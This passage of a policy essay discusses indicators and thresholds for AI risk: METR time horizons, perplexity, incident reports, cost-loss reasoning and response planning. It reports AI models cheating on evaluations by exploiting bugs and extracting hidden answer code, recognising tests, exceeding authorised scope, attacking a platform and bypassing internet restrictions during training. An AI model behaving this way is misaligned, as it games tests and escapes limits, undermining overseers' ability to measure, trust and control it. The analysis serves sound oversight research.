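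To estimate h, however, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

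METR's standard method counts these attempts as failures, which gives an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives an estimate of more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts it. A rule that required safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours would apply to this model under two of the three methods. METR considers none of these figures robust.

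METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well have been right, but an outsider could not have derived it from the indicator. METR was also working under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

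Scores on other tests are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A better successor could not score noticeably higher on either, so neither test could show a further increase in danger.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated evaluations. The new collection has more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer. Harder tasks extend the range of ability that can be measured, but success on them is harder to judge. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers had to score by hand.

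### Incidents

Incidents are the only indicator that measures harm directly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome and existing regulators may be able to act on the reports. Such a system suits harms that begin small, but the first report of an engineered pandemic would come too late.

A count of incidents is also hard to interpret. It can rise because more people use AI or because more of them report problems, and a company that searches carefully for problems will seem worse than one that doesn't, so a fixed number of reports would be a poor threshold. Serious individual events are more useful, particularly near misses inside a company before release. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of AI with uncovering relevant incidents.

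Incidents can also lead to better tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

### AI's share of AI research

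If AI models can do AI research, other dangerous abilities could follow faster than anyone can prepare for them. Karnofsky also expects AI to be able to do AI research before it can do research in most other fields, since developers are actively working on this and experiments give quick results. He would set the tripwire at AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams for a similar total cost, or that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022 to 2024.

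The share of work that AI does and the speed of research are different quantities. If AI did a fraction s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 50 percent would double the speed, and a share of 90 percent would multiply it by ten. In practice, AI also takes time and people must check its work, so the gain would be smaller.

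METR has tried measuring cost instead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each one percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons ranging from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The test covered only one narrow task, the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

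Outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A government could hardly base a legal duty on such a number without being able to see how it was derived.

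### Prediction loss and the perplexity proposal

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. *Prediction loss* measures how well it does this on text that they kept out of the training data:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Perplexity* is e^L, and lower values are better. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

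In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure. He published the company's "log-perplexity" (L) scores on its internal codebase. The third column below converts them into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
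|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks become obsolete every few years, while prediction loss stays informative no matter how much of the research AI does. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. On 30 November (date from NDTV Profit, 2026), OpenAI called perplexity, "alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for shared thresholds. It said the test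 for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the model.

This indicator has no threshold so far. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

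Pachocki himself lists four problems. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, for which it reported a score of 0.819, only because it used the same tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and OpenAI let it use the test text. That text has to stay secret so that developers can't train on it, but then outsiders can't check the scores. An independent auditor could hold the text and run the test.

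His second caveat is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at 0.91 or 0.76, and Pachocki does not know what will appear at 0.69. A limit at 0.69 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, so it would be harder to justify to a sceptic than a limit on helping people make weapons.

The third problem is the most serious if perplexity is used as a trigger. Perplexity doesn't capture progress made after initial training, including most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours by Lee's figures, and a perplexity limit would have missed almost all of that progress.

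Finally, no model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15 percent of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.3, but 44 percent if it were 0.6. Equal falls in loss could therefore represent very different gains in ability.

Critics add that the scores may be unreliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Even so, prediction loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. It would work better as a reason to run other tests than as the only limit.

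### How readings go wrong

A model may have an ability that its testers fail to bring out, a problem known as weak elicitation. Different instructions, further training or better tools can change a test's result considerably. Karnofsky therefore wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can from the model.

Memorised answers can make a model seem more capable than it is. A model that has seen similar problems in training may pass a test without being able to solve new ones, so test designers try to keep both questions and solutions off the public web.

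Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Pachocki expects more of this as prediction improves. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

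Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Developers ordinarily want high benchmark scores and have a reason to train for the test, but when a high score triggers costly safeguards or a delay, they have a reason to test half-heartedly. A compute limit encourages developers to train more efficiently, and a perplexity limit would encourage them to stop the initial training just short of the limit and seek further gains afterwards. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company need only direct its research to areas the rule does not cover.

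### How well evaluations predict harm

Direct evidence is scarce because the most serious harms have not happened and nobody can run the ideal experiment. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. The best available evidence is indirect and concerns whether models that do well on tidy tests also do well at messier work.

METR's November results suggest that the gap is still large for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The small gains in the training contest also suggest a large gap. By contrast, success on tasks with automatically checkable answers kept growing exponentially. A high score on a software test is therefore weak evidence that a model could run a long research or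 criminal project without expert help.

High scores still matter. A malicious user can supply some of the judgement a model lacks, and finding software vulnerabilities takes little judgement because success is easy to check. Harm also depends on conditions that no test of a model covers, such as how strictly suppliers control dangerous materials. Good evaluations can provide reasonable evidence that a model lacks an ability today, but much weaker evidence about how much damage will follow once it has one.

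### Combining indicators

Suppose the government in the worked example adds a second signal that is as accurate as the first and fails for unrelated reasons. If it responds when either signal appears, it catches 96 percent of dangers and has false alarms in 19 percent of safe cases. The expected cost falls from 8.7 to 6.9, so the second signal is worth adding if it costs less than 1.8. If the government waits for both signals, false alarms almost disappear, but it catches only 64 percent of dangers. The expected cost then rises to 10.5, which is worse than restricting at the start.

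The benefit depends on the signals having different weaknesses. If the second signal missed exactly the same dangers as the first but gave its own false alarms, responding to either would cost 9.3, more than using one signal alone. Two behavioural tests may have this problem if a model can recognise them. Training compute, prediction loss and incident reports have less in common, so each is more likely to detect dangers that the others miss.

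Planners can save money by using indicators in sequence. Compute could determine which developers must test their models, prediction loss could determine when they run the expensive trials, and the trial results could determine whether they must add safeguards. But this sequence requires safeguards only after every signal has appeared, so a dangerous model that stays below the compute threshold never reaches the trials. Random checks below the threshold, or a duty to test after a serious incident, would catch some of these models.

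More indicators also mean more disagreement about what the evidence shows. OpenAI's plan to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations" does not specify what happens if the perplexity score indicates a halt but the other results look harmless. A company under commercial pressure could choose whichever reading lets it continue. A plan can prevent this by specifying beforehand which reading prevails. For instance, any single alarm could trigger the response, which would remain in force until an independent tester shows that the alarm was false.

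## Setting the level at which the plan acts

A government that has chosen its indicators still has to decide how high a reading must be before it responds. A threshold that is too low leads the government to restrict harmless models, and one that is too high delays the response until after the damage has begun. The right level depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how long the response takes.

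### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for decisions like this. Suppose that salting a road costs C and that ice on an untreated road would cause a loss of L. If the probability of ice is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L. Salting is worthwhile when this is greater than the cost:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits this model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Two people can respond differently to the same forecast without disagreeing about the weather. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that if the chance of rain is 10 percent, people whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10 percent should protect themselves and everyone else should not.

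In the worked example, restricting AI models costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 60, so the government should restrict them if the probability of danger is above 10/60, or about 17 percent. A signal justifies a restriction and its absence does not, because the two probabilities given earlier fall on either side of this level:

P(danger, given a signal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

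P(danger, given no signal) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

L is the loss that the response prevents, which may be less than the total harm. If a restriction prevented only half the harm, L would be 30 and the threshold would rise to 33 percent. For a company that paid the full cost of restricting its model but suffered only a tenth of the harm, L would be 6. The cost of 10 would exceed that loss, so the company would have no financial reason to restrict the model even if it were certain of the danger.

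The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Weather forecasters can compare theirs with thousands of past days, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. A conditional strategy also has to fix its threshold beforehand, so it will usually do somewhat worse than figures calculated at whichever tested threshold worked best. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the value of its forecasts at that best threshold, and cautions that this is a maximum, not what a threshold fixed beforehand would achieve.

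### Misses and false alarms

Most tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Suppose the signal in the worked example is a score above some cut-off, and the scores of safe and dangerous models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but gives more false alarms.

| Cut-off | False alarms in safe cases | Dangers missed | Expected cost |
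|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50% | 2% | 8.8 |
| Low | 25% | 7% | 7.9 |
| As in the worked example | 10% | 20% | 8.7 |
| High | 5% | 32% | 10.1 |
| Very high | 2% | 47% | 12.2 |

The low cut-off has the lowest cost of the five, even though about 39 percent of its alarms would be false. A higher cut-off would cost more, although critics could cite the false alarms as proof that the government had set the trigger badly. The high cut-off costs slightly more than restricting every model from the start, which costs 10. The best cut-off is very close to the low one. A model that scores exactly at the best cut-off has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, as the cost-loss rule requires.

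When the estimates are uncertain, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a margin of safety that grows with the size and irreversibility of the harm. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people may not exceed 10⁻⁵/N², so the limit for an accident that kills 100 people is 100 times lower than the limit for one that kills ten.

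### Leaving time to respond

A threshold set at the dangerous level is too high, because safeguards take time to build. The *lead time* is the time needed to put a response in place, and the *buffer* is the distance between the threshold and the dangerous level. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by responding when tests indicate that a capability is fairly near, instead of waiting until it is clearly present.

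The size of the buffer follows from three quantities. Suppose that an indicator doubles every D months, that a response takes R months, and that a developer tests its models every T months. In the worst case, the indicator passes the threshold just after a test. Nobody notices for T months, and the safeguards are ready R months later. To be in time, the plan needs:

threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−(R + T)/D)

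If the indicator doubles every four months, tests are three months apart and the response takes nine months, the indicator can double three times before the safeguards are ready. The threshold must then be one-eighth of the dangerous level. For example, if models became dangerous when they could complete 40-hour tasks, the response would have to start when they could complete 5-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Response time | Time between tests | Threshold as a share of the dangerous level |
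|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 months | 3 months | 12.5% |
| 7 months | 9 months | 3 months | 30% |
| 4 months | 9 months | 1 month | 18% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 4 months | None | 3 months | 59% |

A developer whose safeguards are ready can set its threshold almost five times higher than one that needs nine months to build them. Preparation therefore reduces the number of harmless models that a developer has to restrict.

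If the planner misjudges the trend, the safeguards can be ready too late or too early. If the planner expects a doubling every four months and the indicator doubles every three, the danger could arrive three months before the safeguards. If it doubles every seven months, the safeguards will be ready at least nine months early. The threshold also has to allow for measurement error, so it must be half as high if a test may show only half of a model's real ability. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, and no practical buffer could cover an error that large. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new model can be much more capable than its predecessor, so developers have a reason to test during training as well.

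Laws often have the longest lead times. An article in Transformer considers legislation that takes 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would double six times in that period, so lawmakers would have to start when models reach 1/64 of the dangerous level. If danger began at 40-hour tasks, they would have to start at tasks of under 40 minutes, which the best models passed long ago. The article recommends creating the legal framework now but not yet writing specific triggers into it, because too little is known about which to choose.

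A plan can also use two thresholds, a low one for starting preparations and a higher one for restricting models. A false alarm at the lower threshold wastes only the preparations.

### The Thames Estuary and adaptive pathways

Flood planners in London use the same reasoning. The Thames Barrier and the walls along the river protect the city from storm surges, but rising seas will eventually make them inadequate, and nobody knows exactly when. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The agency assumed the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also identified options for water levels up to 2.7 metres higher.

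The agency set out possible sequences of measures, from raising existing walls to building a new barrier, rather than building for the worst case immediately. It chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of the defences. Planners estimate when each measure will stop being sufficient and set the decision date early enough to allow for planning and construction. Under the 2023 update, the authorities must choose a long-term replacement or upgrade by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070.

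In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a general method of this kind, called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet its goals, called its "adaptation tipping point". They then draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, on which each tipping point is a station where the plan must switch to another measure. They monitor conditions to see when a change is approaching and whether it will come earlier than expected.

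Suppose a barrier becomes inadequate after one metre of sea-level rise, and a new one takes 30 years to build. Planners must decide to build it by the time the sea has risen 70 centimetres if the rate is one centimetre a year, or 40 centimetres if the rate is two. They subtract the rise expected during construction from the failure level because the sea rises fairly steadily. For an AI indicator that keeps doubling, planners have to divide the failure level by the indicator's expected growth factor over the lead time, which leaves a much larger buffer below it.

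The comparison has limits. Engineers can calculate how much water will overtop a wall, and tide gauges measure the sea directly, but nobody can calculate the task length at which an AI model becomes dangerous. A 30-year lead time also allows several reviews of the plan, while a nine-month one allows only a few tests. AI planners can still work backwards from failure, but they will be much less sure at what point failure would occur.

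### Vague and precise thresholds

Working backwards requires a precise definition of the dangerous level, and most developers have only a loose one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what the model can do, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has conceded that many models already meet the literal wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and that this wording does not match the risk it had in mind.

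A vaguely worded threshold lets a company take account of results it did not foresee, but also lets the company reinterpret it once a valuable model is ready. A precise number is easier to check but can give a false impression of certainty. In Anthropic's trials of how much models help people with biological protocols, people scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it, just below the preset warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that these were small trials reported without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

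For cyber risk, they propose a minimum standard for all companies, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A company would have to adopt stricter safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Earlier models never completed it, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The rule has to specify in advance how much computation a model can use, because models succeed more often when they can use more.

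Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. This doesn't work, because the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 percent would exclude two successes in ten, where it is about 2.5 percent, but include six in ten, where it is about 26 percent. Someone would then have to justify the 5 percent, and Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid that kind of argument by choosing zero.

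Their threshold for automated AI research is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They chose it as the least demanding standard compatible with all three companies' wording. If an indicator that normally doubles every four months sped up fivefold, it would grow about 13-fold in three months. That growth would exceed the eightfold buffer calculated above before anyone could confirm that the trigger had been met.

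### Who has to prove what

A plan also has to specify what happens if the tests are inconclusive. It can require a response only once testers have shown that a model has the dangerous capability, or whenever they have not ruled it out.

Suppose a model fails the simulated network attack ten times in a row. Testers have not shown that it has the capability, but they have not ruled it out either. A model that succeeded 26 percent of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row. After ten failures, the developer could therefore release the model under a "capability shown" rule but not under a "capability not ruled out" rule.

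A developer benefits from running few or weak tests if testers have to show the capability, but has a reason to test thoroughly if they have to rule it out, because uncertainty then counts against the developer. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy calls for developers to give "a compelling argument" that their models do not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. But as Anterola and colleagues observe, it does not specify in advance which test results would settle the question.

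No test can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a rule that required full proof of its absence would restrict every model. The plan therefore has to state how much doubt is acceptable, which can be calculated with the cost-loss rule. The acceptable level is 17 percent in the worked example. If the possible harm were 200 units, it would be 5 percent, and a negative test would no longer lower the doubt enough. The stricter burden of proof therefore makes most sense for the most severe harms, and several developers applied it to weapons advice in 2025.

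### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Lawmakers face the same question about the burden of proof. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year, objected that there was little scientific evidence of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

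*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads to delay, partly because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some social effects are also much harder to measure than test performance. A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, but that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

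Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to postpone regulation. They complain that the 2024 article left out industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations but gave no details. Such conflicts of interest are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

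In the worked example, requiring 95 percent certainty would be too strict, because the government would not act on a signal that raised the probability of danger to 77 percent. It would pay for monitoring but never restrict anything, and its expected cost would be 20, compared with 8.7 if it followed the signal. It could wait for a second independent signal, which would raise the probability to about 96 percent, but it would then miss many more dangers than if it acted on the first.

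Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The cost-loss rule supports this distinction, since a less burdensome measure needs less evidence to justify it. They concede that paperwork can be a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding measures, and that voters and lawmakers are entitled to act on what they learn.

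Advocates of evidence-based policy have since defined evidence broadly. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier article, count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They also recommend policies that generate evidence. The report is not a direct reply to Casper and colleagues, but it leaves the two sides fairly close on transparency. They still differ in emphasis over how much evidence should be needed to justify expensive restrictions.

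Conditional strategies could narrow this disagreement further. The 2024 article called for a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as particular model capabilities, with policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Anyone who thinks the present evidence is too weak can be asked what evidence would be enough. The Transformer article suggests that people who refuse to name any may simply oppose regulation.

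### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Many other industries set limits on the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

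*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies mostly use capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. One developer's framework mentions thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the framework zero for quantifying the risk the developer would tolerate.

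The same capability threshold can correspond to very different levels of risk, depending on how often people try to misuse the model. Karnofsky's figure of 10 percent is the chance that one malicious user would succeed with a model's help. If five people tried each year, the chance of at least one success in a given year would be 41 percent. If one person tried every ten years, the chance would be about 1 percent a year.

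Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in thresholds defined directly in terms of risk. Regulators could compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. A company that had already stated how much risk it would accept could not see an estimate and then decide that the result was tolerable. It could also choose the cheapest safeguards that kept the risk below the limit.

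The main obstacle is estimating the risk. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly probability of an accident is below one in a million would take about three million years without one. Aircraft engineers can instead test components and combine their failure rates, but researchers understand much less about how AI systems fail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that it is hard to anticipate all the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that machine learning has no agreed standards for quantifying such risks.

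Probability limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into stages and asking different assessors to estimate each one, so that nobody can easily steer the final result. But errors can still multiply. If a scenario has five stages and every assessor's estimate is half the true value, the combined probability will be 1/32 of the true value.

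Anterola and colleagues show how far current methods can go. They estimate the yearly harm that AI adds by comparing attacks with and without it:

added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. Subscript 1 means with AI and subscript 0 means without it. The sum covers every type of attack. For public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate about $68 billion a year in added cyber harm, not counting the benefits of AI for defenders. Keeping that harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

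These figures are very uncertain because they depend on an estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many other inputs are the authors' own assumptions. The authors therefore propose a cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. They decline to set a threshold for biological weapons because no existing test is suitable and sophisticated attacks have been too rare to check the estimates against experience.

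Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using probabilities indirectly for now. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable risk, because people outside the companies would suffer much of the harm. But regulators disagree. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

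## Preparing the response, and what developers did when thresholds were reached

A threshold set well below the dangerous level gives people time to respond, but that time is useful only if they know what to do with it. They can do most of the work before any model reaches the threshold: build and test the safeguards, decide who will order the response, settle the legal authority for it, find the staff and rehearse. Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI companies learned which of these preparations they had made.

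### What has to exist beforehand

Nobody knows how well a safeguard works until skilled people have tried to defeat it, a practice developers call red-teaming. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched that July. OpenAI gave the institute safeguard prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. The work was not tied to any single launch, so the testers could find weaknesses while OpenAI still had time to fix them.

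A response also needs someone with the authority to order it, and a rule for cases where they cannot decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own research. Monitoring software sends its most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which Forlini (2026) in Fortune identifies as the training run or evaluation.

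About a month after OpenAI published this rule, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. That is five times as long as OpenAI allowed for its most urgent alerts. A rehearsal might have exposed both the faulty automatic stop and the confusion.

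A government needs legal power to make a company stop a training run. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Officials would also need to know who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. They partly depend on companies to volunteer information. When OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026, a White House official said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

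Safeguards take computing power and people as well. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It is doing this while it delays training its next model. The delay might have been shorter if it had moved them earlier.

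### Capability-based planning

A government has to prepare for any kind of AI crisis, not just the dangers of one developer's models. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual method, which they call "predict-then-act". Officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register. But the UK had not planned for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so its preparations were of little use against COVID-19. AI is even harder to predict, and the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

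Their alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", comes from the same tradition of planning under deep uncertainty as the adaptive pathways for flood defence. Officials list the abilities they would need in many possible futures, acquire the most widely useful ones, and revisit the list when agreed warning signs appear. For example, officials can plan for an AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers without knowing how likely that is. They can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

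A developer's if-then commitment covers only that developer's actions. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents assume that some agency can investigate the report and contain the problem. Mengesha and colleagues find that nobody has specified the government's part, and their method is designed to help do so.

The method has four steps. In this context, a capability is something a government can do, not something an AI model can do.

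1. Planners collect scenarios from four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they ask three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. This prevents the list from merely reflecting recent fears. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the American government used for emergency planning concerned terrorism.
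2. They list capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power.
3. They rate every capability in every scenario. Three yes-or-no ratings record whether it meets a need (A), whether a competent government could use it without specific preparation (D), and whether the response would fail without it (N). Two further ratings from 1 to 3 cover its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X).
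4. They choose a decision rule. For example, a "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects:

no-regret score = share of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

The rule contains no probabilities, so officials who disagree about which crisis is likely can still use it. But Mengesha and colleagues concede that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results, because a library with many cyberattack scenarios will favour defences against cyberattacks.

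They tried the method on only 13 of their 65 capabilities and rated each no more than twice, so the results are only illustrative. Twelve of the 13 would need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only measures that could change the outcome by themselves. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent, which suggests that responders need the ability to stop a model as well as to coordinate.

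In some scenarios involving loss of control, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities. If each had a 95 percent chance of working and they failed independently, all 12 would work only 54 percent of the time. For the whole response to reach the 88.5 percent reliability that the worked example required, each capability would have to work 99 percent of the time. A government that has prepared most of a response may therefore be much less ready than it thinks.

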